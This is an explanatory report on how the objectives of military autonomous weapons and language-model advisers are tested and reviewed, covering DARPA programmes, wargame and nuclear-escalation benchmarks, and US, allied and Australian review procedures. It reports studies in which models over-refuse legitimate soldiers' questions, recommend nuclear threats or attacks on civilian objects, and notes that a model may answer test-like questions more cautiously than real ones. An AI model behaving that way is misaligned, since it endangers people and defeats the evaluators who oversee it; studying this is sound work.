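The Ethical Control project at the US Naval Postgraduate School starts from the orders instead of the machine's behaviour. Its researchers write a robot's mission in a strict format that both people and software can read. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) explain in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* that each goal can end in three ways: the robot succeeds, fails permanently, or detects that continuing would break an ethical constraint. The third outcome has its own branch because the robot should often respond differently than it would to an ordinary failure, for example by asking a commander for permission.

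Software then translates the orders into logical statements and searches them for contradictions. For the convoy, it might find that one order sends the drone back to search the same zone forever, or that the orders forbid attacks near hospitals but the drone can't recognise hospitals. A human commander approves the orders, and the software checks them before launch, while they can still be rewritten. The project's example missions include rescuing a sailor who has fallen overboard and defending a merchant ship from pirates.

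A proof of this kind is stronger evidence than a simulation in one respect, because it covers every path through the orders, while a simulator samples only some possible runs. According to Brutzman and colleagues, the method can show that no path leads the robot to break a constraint. But, like the governor, it works only if the robot recognises what is in front of it, here well enough to tell when a breach is imminent. The method also assumes that whoever wrote the plan has already settled any conflict between priorities.

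The published checks are still basic. The Naval Postgraduate School's project website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, lists queries that find a mission's first goal, its branches and any loops. It leaves for future work a query to confirm that the necessary ethical constraints are present, so a mission with no constraints could still be free of contradictions. The researchers also want "human warfighters and commanders (not just engineers)" to approve unmanned systems as qualified, which is close to TNO's 2019 claim. They list this approval among the work still to do, along with massive testing in simulation and trials at sea.

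### What can a pass prove?

A system that passes every test may still fail on rare occasions. If a drone completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 215 clean runs, the rate could be as high as about one in 72. Ruling out the one-in-10,000 error rate from the earlier Patriot example would take about 30,000 clean runs. This is feasible because Kitware's software can generate tens of thousands of variations, but only for situations that someone thought to include. If the simulator contains no shepherds, for example, simulated runs can't show how the drone treats a shepherd with a rifle.

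Averages can also hide a frequent failure. If all 135 of Kitware's checks counted equally and a drone failed the one about bystanders every time, its overall confidence would still be 99.3%. Diller and colleagues avoided this by reporting the attribute separately, and anyone who uses such a score should insist on seeing the lower-level results.

Simulated people and places are also simpler than real ones. DARPA accepts that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors see, and Diller and colleagues say their simulator can't test whether a physical kill switch works. Shared tools create another risk. Duality AI (2025), which makes the simulator in the Kitware study, announced that it was also working with CoVar's team. If its virtual civilians behave too predictably, two apparently independent tests could miss the same problems.

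Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, which reviewed 240 documented test practices. They studied agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. They found that established test methods rely on the assumptions that people can specify what a system should do, that it stays stable, that results for its parts hold for the whole, and that people can supervise it. They argue that test results for agentic systems may satisfy an official process but "do not warrant the inference from tested to fielded behavior". Heather Frase's company, Veraitech, was on Kitware's ASIMOV team, so the warning comes partly from an insider. The warning applies less to a simple drone with fixed software, where some of these assumptions are reasonable.

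### Critics of ASIMOV

Some critics doubt that ethics can be measured. Peter Asaro, a vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. He is probably right about character, but a test can be useful without measuring it. A driving test doesn't show whether someone is a good person, but it keeps some dangerous drivers off the road. Kitware's finding about bystanders is useful in the same way. Asaro's objection weakens the claim at the top of Arkin's chain, that a weapon "acts ethically", more than it weakens the checks at the bottom.

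A philosopher whose own team had applied unsuccessfully objected to the choice of contractors. The philosopher said it sounded like a satirical headline that DARPA was paying Raytheon, a subsidiary of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons Raytheon would make. This is a serious worry because a manufacturer has an interest in a test that its products can pass. The independent government team is a partial safeguard, provided it has the authority to reject a contractor's test. Asaro was less surprised, saying that contractors decide the ethics of their own weapons anyway.

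The magazine also suggested that DARPA had split the money into small awards because it expected the research to fail. That inference is weak, since DARPA had announced multiple awards in its call for proposals.

Klausutis was not available for the article. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, came closest to replying. She said she was not claiming that DARPA thinks a computer can capture ethics, only that it would be useful to "show more definitively whether or not we can or can't". This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means DARPA should publish a negative result as prominently as a positive one.

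### When a number becomes permission

Jeremy Davis, another philosopher who had applied for the contract, feared that soldiers would justify a killing by saying the computer had told them to. A readiness level could give commanders a similar excuse. DARPA compares its levels to the US National Electrical Code, the standard for safe wiring. People generally treat passing an inspection under that code as permission to switch on the power. Arkin and colleagues likewise want commanders to use the levels to deploy weapons with "justified confidence".

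*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a scheme for autonomous spacecraft, addresses part of this danger by rating a system's capability and people's trust in it on separate scales. High trust in a system with low readiness is a sign of over-confidence. Patriot in 2003 would probably have rated high on trust and low on readiness.

A readiness level would also be safer if it were always reported with the test conditions. "Level 1" alone sounds like a property of the drone, but a commander who reads "Level 1 against vehicle convoys, in daylight, with no civilians nearby, for this version of the software" can tell when the level no longer applies. She would still need a lawyer's advice on each attack, because the lawyer who defined the baseline did not assess the circumstances of that attack.

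## How are the objectives of a language model checked against expert judgement?

In the air-defence example, the weight w sets how heavily the system counts civilian casualties, and anyone can look it up. Training a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as Claude, adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can find such a weight among them. A headquarters that uses a model to compare plans or advise a commander therefore has to infer the model's objectives from its recommendations.

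Emergency medicine offers a fairly clean example of how to do this. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), researchers gave GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models 1,248 variants of triage cases, in which someone has to decide how urgently a patient needs care. They compared each model's decisions with its own probability estimates. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model puts the chance of an emergency at 10% and sends the patient to hospital. That makes sense only if

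0.1 × cost of a missed emergency > 0.9 × cost of a false alarm

so the model is treating a missed emergency as more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it sends another patient home at 5%, the ratio must be below 19. More cases narrow the range further. The implied priorities varied substantially between models, and clinicians could not easily anticipate them. When the researchers told the models which priorities to use, the Claude models all shifted in the right direction, but generally not far enough.

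A military plan can go wrong in many more than two ways, so its implied weights are harder to recover. Asking the model about its values would be quicker, but its answer may not match what it does. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms. But when they then had to choose between the two to make the next prediction in a task, they significantly favoured the algorithm in 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, and the human in three.

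### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The most direct comparison of language models with military and security experts is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis in which an American carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia boats. The teams first set rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. After the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia, they planned what to do next.

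The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams of six playing the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The oldest model therefore had the best score, but it was also more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. The count weights every action equally, so a match on gathering domestic intelligence counts as much as a match on opening fire. "About as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed a modest one.

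The president's instructions set three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Worryingly, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities than when it didn't. The model may have given the first priority far more weight than the third, though the experiment can't confirm that.

The simulated teams also reached their decisions differently from the experts. Their members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the members as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. Real teams of pacifists and sociopaths would presumably have chosen differently from each other, so the models matched some of the experts' choices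 but did not reproduce how people's values affect what they choose.

### Experts who write the questions but don't answer them

Repeating a wargame with 214 experts for each new model release is expensive. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have built cheaper tests, in which experts write the scenarios and only the models respond to them.

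*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, which postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students wrote and reviewed. Putting different countries into the same scenarios produced 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended more escalation than the other four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

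In the team's second test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by two specialists with doctorates in international relations. The specialists reviewed each other's work, and a third person checked it. Military officers on research fellowships then judged a subset of the scenarios and found all of them valid. The models answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the 76 escalation scenarios, they chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

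The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. But the models often gave different answers to an identical question, even when the only change was the order of the options:

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, some not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
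| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Someone who tries a model only a few times can miss recommendations they would object to. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an evaluator has an 80% chance of missing it in a single run and a 33% chance of missing it in five (0.8⁵). They would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A consistent model isn't necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent on these questions and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

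The models' answers varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, the lowest figure for any country. A conclusion from the 2025 benchmark that models push the United States towards escalation would not have held for nuclear threats. Some of the variation may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

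In the main test, the models could only cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed cooperating on conditions. Some of the refusals in the main test therefore probably occurred because the models couldn't choose conditional cooperation.

A model's answer to a single question is also little guide to how it would behave in a long crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. He found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating, although full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever made concessions or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was also tested in the benchmark, where fewer than 2%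 of any model's escalation answers used nuclear weapons. A commander could learn little from that figure about how the same model might behave after an opponent had escalated several times.

No expert answered the questions in either benchmark. The results can show that GLM threatens nuclear force more readily than ERNIE, but not which model's answers are closer to what experienced officials would advise. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the nuclear study and recommend collecting expert answers next. They left out expert answers because experts can disagree sharply, so a useful comparison would need answers from a wide range of people.

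### Law exams and refusals

The law of armed conflict gives evaluators more definite answers to check a model against. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests 21 models with 519 questions drawn from the US law of war, rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which governs the conduct of defence personnel. The models varied substantially in how well they followed these rules, and the study reports systematic failures.

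A model that knows a rule may still break it during a conflict, so evaluators also need tests in which the model has to act. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 90 simulated crises in three regions and recorded what they chose to attack. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. *WARBENCH* (2026) adds extreme stress to its scenarios to expose blind spots about international law. But evaluators can use the law as an answer key only for clear breaches, such as bombing a school, and not for most judgements of proportionality.

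A model may also refuse to answer. It should refuse to help with a massacre, but a soldier could die if it refuses to explain how to treat a blast wound. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), US Army veterans, led by a man with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote realistic questions that soldiers might ask. The researchers deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the measured refusal rates would be higher than those soldiers meet in ordinary use.

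Refusals were difficult to count. A search for typical phrases could not distinguish a flat refusal from a polite change of subject or an honest lack of information. When the researchers had another language model do the counting, it often marked complete answers as refusals because their content triggered its own safety training. They combined the two methods. They also used software to remove requests for illegal activities from one set of questions, leaving 1,047. The filtered set can show whether a model refuses too often, but not whether it would refuse an unlawful order.

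### Matching one medic at a time

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. When the programme was announced, its manager, Matt Turek, said that conventional evaluation fails in such cases because it requires people to agree on the right outcome (DARPA, 2022). The programme instead measures how particular experts decide, sets an algorithm to decide in the same way, and tests whether people would delegate decisions to it. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as this willingness to delegate.

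The first domain was battlefield triage. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used 62 scenarios by cognitive scientists, who had drawn partly on interviews with triage experts. Each scenario tests one of six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion or "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well. The scenario's author labelled each possible answer as high or low on that attribute, and at least one colleague checked the label. To make a model favour moral desert, for example, the software goes through three steps:

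1. It asks the model five times to decide as someone high in moral desert would.
2. It asks five more times for the decision of someone low in moral desert.
3. It adds a point for every answer in the first group, subtracts one for every answer in the second, and picks the option with the highest total.

If option A gets four of the first five answers and one of the second five, it scores 3, while option B scores −3. Before this procedure, the larger Llama 2 model matched the target answer about half the time, whether the target was high or low. Afterwards it matched 83% of the high targets and 86% of the low ones. The Falcon model barely improved. These were small models from 2023, and the test compared their answers with labels from the scenarios' authors, not with the choices of working medics.

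*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example from later software in which the patients included a thief and someone who had tried to stop the theft. With the moral desert setting high, the model chose to treat the person who had tried to stop the thief before treating the thief, because he had more "moral merit".

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 military medical personnel, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant first made a series of triage decisions, from which the researchers measured four attributes. The participant then saw decisions from three AIs, one that matched them closely, one that matched them poorly and one that was unadjusted, and rated their trust in each. Participants trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted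 for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either the matched AI or the unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Because they had to choose one of the two, this doesn't show that they would have preferred either AI to deciding for themselves.

Two of the four attributes raise a more serious problem because they conflict with the first Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which wounded soldier is treated first. "Merit focus" means giving priority according to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation, and "affiliation focus" means favouring patients from one's own military unit. A medic who favours his own unit could get a machine that does the same, and trust it more for that reason. Matching an expert is therefore a poor substitute for validation unless someone with authority has first decided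 which of the expert's tendencies the machine may copy. The programme's measurements could help with that decision, because they reveal preferences that the medic might never have put into words.

The programme has since moved on to cyber security. According to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the programme contractor Kitware, DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85%. Britain's defence laboratory has also tested with DARPA whether personnel would delegate medical decisions, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*. Delegation is a risky target because people, like the Patriot crews who trusted their software, can delegate bad decisions as easily as good ones.

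### Designing a sounder check

Suppose a headquarters wants to use a language model to advise the air-defence unit beside the town. Officers, military lawyers and people who know the town should write the scenarios, and a wider group should answer them before seeing the model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues used expert answers and the nuclear benchmark used repeated runs, but a sound check needs both. It should also account for how much the experts agree. If they split evenly between two plans, the headquarters learns little from which one the model picks. If 19 out of 20 would hold fire and the model recommends shooting in three runs out of ten, the headquarters has found a serious fault.

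A model can give the same answer as an expert for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats agreement on a decision separately from agreement on the reasoning behind it. Reading the model's explanation only partly solves the problem. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), interviewer Gregory Allen pointed out that a model's explanation often bears no resemblance to what caused its answer. Turek agreed, but added that people also make up explanations afterwards.

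A better method is to change one fact at a time. Suppose the experts and the model both reject a shot because debris might fall on a hospital. The evaluators can move the hospital ten kilometres away and change nothing else. The experts will now probably approve the shot, while a model that was reacting to the word "hospital" will still reject it. Rewording or translating the question, however, should not change the answer. Jensen and colleagues cite a failure of this kind from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

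The model should not have seen the cases before. The CSIS researchers kept most of their 2025 scenarios private for this reason, but they published all of the nuclear ones. Publishing scenarios lets other people check the work, but developers may then train future models on them, deliberately or by accident. A headquarters could publish a sample and keep the rest secret.

A model may also recognise an unfamiliar case as a test. A question about "Actor A" with five lettered options looks much more like an exam than a message from a duty officer, and a model could answer it more cautiously than it would answer the officer. Evaluators can reduce this risk by presenting cases in the format the staff use and giving the model the same maps, documents and software. They need to do so anyway, because these materials can change the model's answers.

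The results apply only to the model version tested. Researchers replaced all seven models in the 2025 benchmark with newer ones for the nuclear benchmark 17 months later. A headquarters would have to repeat its check after each update or any change to the model's standing instructions or the documents it can access. The experts' answers remain usable as long as the cases stay secret and the law and the mission don't change, so most retests would need computing time and someone to read the results, but not a new panel.

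## Which official bodies do this work today?

A government office usually has to approve a weapon before troops may use it, whereas a headquarters can recheck its own language model after an update. These offices mostly check whether a weapon is lawful and reliable. Few are responsible for judging whether a machine's objectives are the right ones, and the arrangement that comes closest, in Australia, has no power to stop a weapon.

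| Arrangement | Who takes part | When it acts | Can it stop a system? | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon review under Article 36 | Reviewers chosen by each state, usually including military lawyers | Between early study and adoption, often late | Yes, if the state finds the weapon unlawful | Legality |
| US senior review | Two under secretaries and the second-highest military officer | Before formal development and again before fielding | Yes, but many systems are exempt | Human judgement over force, reliability and legality |
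| US operational test office | Pentagon test specialists | Before fielding and after later changes | It can refuse to approve a test plan for a major programme | Reliability in realistic conditions |
| Australian method | Developers and the experts they invite | Throughout design | No | Ethical and legal risks, which may include objectives |

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state judges its own weapons, and the article does not say who must take part. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Pentagon has its own rules for legal review. Governments rarely publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how often a review has changed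 a design.

A legal review covers less than validation does, because it can rule out the worst objectives but can't choose among the rest. A reviewer could object to a weight on civilian casualties so low that the air-defence system would cause excessive harm. But if she found that the system makes lawful decisions with a weight of either 0.5 or 2, she would have no legal reason to prefer one to the other.

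States also typically carry out reviews near the end of the buying process, when the people involved can no longer revise the design together, as Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. If a lawyer discovers then that the gate guns can't detect a driver trying to surrender, the army has to pay for a redesign, restrict how it uses the guns or give them up. Roberson and colleagues want reviews to begin during early design.

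Systems that learn create a different problem because their software may change every month, while a rifle that passes a review will work in much the same way ten years later. Suppose engineers retrain the program that warns the guard about possible car bombs every month, and each update changes its answer for 2% of vehicles (an invented figure). After a year, the program could disagree with the reviewed version about up to 24% of vehicles, although no single update looked important. Software that stays the same can also become unsuitable if its surroundings change. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles, for example, were unsuitable for the crowded skies over Iraq.

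The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sensibly requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Because the comparison is always with the approved version, small updates can add up to a substantial change. Someone therefore has to keep measuring the difference and decide when it has become substantial. The directive assigns this monitoring to the armed services, together with the Pentagon's research and testing offices.

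### Three officials and two approvals

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The department's general counsel coordinates the legal review.

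The first approval is useful because it comes before the Pentagon has spent most of the money. The three officials also have authority that Patriot's evaluator lacked. Two are appointed by an elected government and the third is a senior officer. These are roughly the people Elands and colleagues wanted involved, though no legislator takes part.

Some of the directive's standards come close to validation. A weapon must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must also finish an attack within a time and area consistent with their intentions, or stop or request further instructions. These standards would lead an official to ask whether a drone does what its commander wants, but not necessarily how many civilian casualties the software treats as equal to one stopped drone.

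The Pentagon's research and AI offices must also turn its five ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Whoever writes these requirements faces the same difficulty as the teams behind ASIMOV's readiness levels, so the three officials might approve a weapon without knowing that an engineer chose a morally important threshold.

Many systems don't go through the senior review at all. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It also exempts weapons that defend a manned base against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they are meant to hit objects, not people. Applied to the examples used so far, the rules give these results:

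| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guns at the base gate | No | A guard gives the order to fire |
| Air defence beside the town | No, if an operator supervises it | It defends a base and shoots at drones |
| Language model that ranks plans | No | The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons |
| Drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes | None of the exemptions applies |

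The exemption for air defence is reasonable because incoming drones leave little time and destroying one does not kill a pilot. But the exemption depends on what the weapon aims at, while the moral problem in the example was debris falling on people nobody aimed at. The weight w could therefore determine the danger to a whole town without any of the three officials seeing it.

Exempt weapons still need testing and approval through the normal procedures. The directive also requires the acquisition office to ensure that its guidance calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. That record would be a convenient place to state the objectives too.

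Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for allowing officials to waive some senior reviews and for leaving key terms ambiguous. An obvious example is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A flexible standard has some advantages, since a guard with ten seconds to decide can't exercise judgement in the same way as a planner with ten days. But it also lets a department that wants a weapon decide for itself what is appropriate.

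### Faster approvals and fewer testers

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still the best guide to the procedure.

The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour to pursue "a given set of objectives". Testers can therefore confirm that a system is steerable without checking whether its objectives are good. The White House leaves responsibility for the objectives with commanders and agency heads, whom it holds accountable for respecting the law and civil liberties.

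The memorandum also limits what a developer can do if it disagrees. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A developer can still warn that its model is unsuitable for a task, but it can't enforce the warning by switching the model off. This makes it more important that someone inside the government has the time and skill to assess the warning.

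The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the office with the most relevant skill. It sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. At the same time, a Senate committee wanted to make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

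The committee's bill, finished on 10 June, would write the senior review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by changing a directive. It would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, which investigators could compare with the agreed objectives. A central register would collect failures and near misses, as staff do in the operation cycle of TNO's SOTEF loop. But the House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

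Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to shorten its approvals. Secretary Hegseth signed an order on counter-drone weapons on 28 September, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the order, lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim approval while others complete the paperwork. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued counter-drone guidance in November. That guidance appears to be this order, so some details may have changed.

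The case for speed is strong, because drones that nobody stops also kill people. Ten days may be plenty for a jammer that another service has already examined, but it is less clear that this is enough for software that chooses which drones to shoot down over a town. If the earlier review assumed an empty desert, ten days is even less likely to be enough, and someone has to decide whether using the software over a town counts as a material change.

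The order also makes refusing harder than approving. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for one who approves. The rule will expose officials who delay without good reason, but it may also discourage lawyers from raising reasonable doubts.

The targeting doctrine that Pentagon officials revised in April says faster warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for an autonomous warfare command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The Senate committee had suggested a similar command to develop doctrine and train troops. If the new command gets those tasks, its officers could influence the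 purposes of autonomous weapons more directly than the three officials who review them.

In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A test office can supply part of that confidence, but only if someone has first written down what the military intends.

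### Britain, NATO and the Netherlands

Britain's rules for defence AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, dated November 2024. The Cove summarises the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles, which its members adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

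Although these phrases sound alike, oversight is weaker than judgement. A guard who watches a screen and can press a stop button has oversight of the gate guns, but he exercises little judgement if he has no time to work out whether a car is a bomb. The word "appropriate" also leaves the hardest part to whoever applies the standard, so two allies could accept the same text and field very different weapons.

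NATO created its Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to help members put the principles into practice. Members own most of the alliance's weapons and approve them through their own procedures, so the board is better placed to spread common methods than to stop a particular system. In the Netherlands, the research consortium ELSA Lab Defence studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. It has much the same kinds of expertise as TNO's proposed stakeholder team, but as a research group it can only advise.

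### The Canberra workshop

Australia went further in asking a large group of experts how to build military AI ethically. From 30 July to 1 August 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra. They came from the defence department and other government agencies, universities, industry and civil society. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe how the organisers collected their views. (Roberson and colleagues later used the same main title for their article on Athena AI.)

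Participants sat at eight tables, each covering a different use of AI, such as applying force, protecting troops or managing personnel. They wrote short claims on a website that worked like a discussion forum. A reasonable person had to be able to accept or reject each claim, and the organisers encouraged words such as "ought", "permitted" and "never". Their example was that dogs ought to be the only pets allowed in an aircraft cabin. Other participants could vote on a claim and add evidence for or against it. The site stayed open for 30 days after the meeting.

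This method had some strengths. The organisers invited participants to post even claims they doubted or did not believe, which made it easier to raise unpopular ideas. They also wanted to hear from people who say little in meetings. When others used the site earlier, junior people in an organisation contributed more ideas than their superiors and received more support for them. A sergeant who disagrees with a general may find it easier to type an objection than to say it in person.

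The organisers based the method on Bayesian epistemology, a theory of how people should change their beliefs in response to evidence. They reasoned that a claim is easier to defend if many different people have examined it and the evidence comes from independent sources. But participants shared tables and could read one another's posts, so their views were not fully independent. The organisers had also posted some claims beforehand, including a set adapted from an engineering association's guidelines, and these may have influenced the discussion. Even a well-documented claim about what an army "ought" to do may rest on a moral judgement that evidence cannot settle.

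Devitt and colleagues sorted the results into twenty topics under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. They decided not to propose a single set of principles because the participants had noticed that existing sets could conflict. The organisers instead developed three tools for projects:

- a checklist for developing an ethical AI system
- a risk matrix that lists each ethical risk and what the project will do about it
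- for larger programmes whose ethical risk is above a certain threshold, a formal legal and ethical plan that the contractor must write

These tools can make objectives explicit. For the air-defence system, one line of the matrix might read "the weight on civilian casualties may be too low" and name the officer who has to resolve it. But a risk appears in the matrix only if someone thinks of it, and the tools do not specify what the weight should be. The report states that it is not an official position of the Australian defence department.

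The report discloses that Kate Devitt, who led the planning with an air force officer, owned the intellectual property in the website, which the workshop used on a free trial. This is a reason to want someone else to assess how well the site worked, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Athena AI

Athena AI is a targeting aid made by a small Australian company of the same name. It looks for people and objects that troops may not attack, including civilians, wounded soldiers, people who are surrendering and buildings with protected symbols, and alerts the operator when it finds one. It also shows the operator its confidence and the probability of blast damage. Roberson and colleagues describe how the company built it with outside experts:

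1. A former legal officer in the Australian armed forces wrote scenarios in which troops had to make difficult decisions with limited information. Academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them.
2. Philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and specialists in human performance met the developers to discuss how software could support humanitarian law and the rules of engagement.
3. Their discussions produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework and a plan for building it into the software.
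4. Engineers, military personnel and others worked through questions about the data, such as what would happen if the system mislabelled something.
5. The team put the ethical risks into a matrix, with a person responsible for each one, and returned to it at every project milestone.

The team reviews the framework every six months, considering the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapon-review experts. This suits a learning system much better than a single review at the end. However, a harmful update could come up to six months before the next scheduled review, so the team also needs to test each new version. Roberson and colleagues say the team can trace every version to its training data, its test results and the standard it had to meet.

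The legal officer's work is the closest real example of what Elands and colleagues called for in 2019. He helped determine what the software should do before the engineers wrote its rules. The ethicists and lawyers then worked on those rules, a larger role than that of Patriot's user juries, who answered questions about displays.

The task was also easier than writing an ethical goal function. Athena marks people and objects that the law already protects, so its experts had to agree on constraints, most of which states had accepted long ago. It shows the probability of blast damage and leaves the operator to decide how much is acceptable, so the designers never needed a weight like w. This is probably a wise choice for a targeting aid, but it means the project can't show whether experts could agree on such a weight.

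### What does the Athena case prove?

The article shows that a small company can involve soldiers, lawyers and philosophers early and still produce a working system. This matters because Heijnen and colleagues worried that such a process would take more time and money than some participants have. According to Roberson and colleagues, the company also gained business from its reputation, so the effort benefited it commercially.

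The article does not show that the process made the system better. One of its six authors works for Athena AI, and four work for Trusted Autonomous Systems, the research centre that helped design the system's ethical and legal features. They know the project well, but they have reasons to see it as a success. They write that the team has created "a genuine ethics-focused culture", which an outsider would find hard to check. They give no error rates, no comparison with a system built without the experts, and no example of a serious fault that engineers missed and an expert found.

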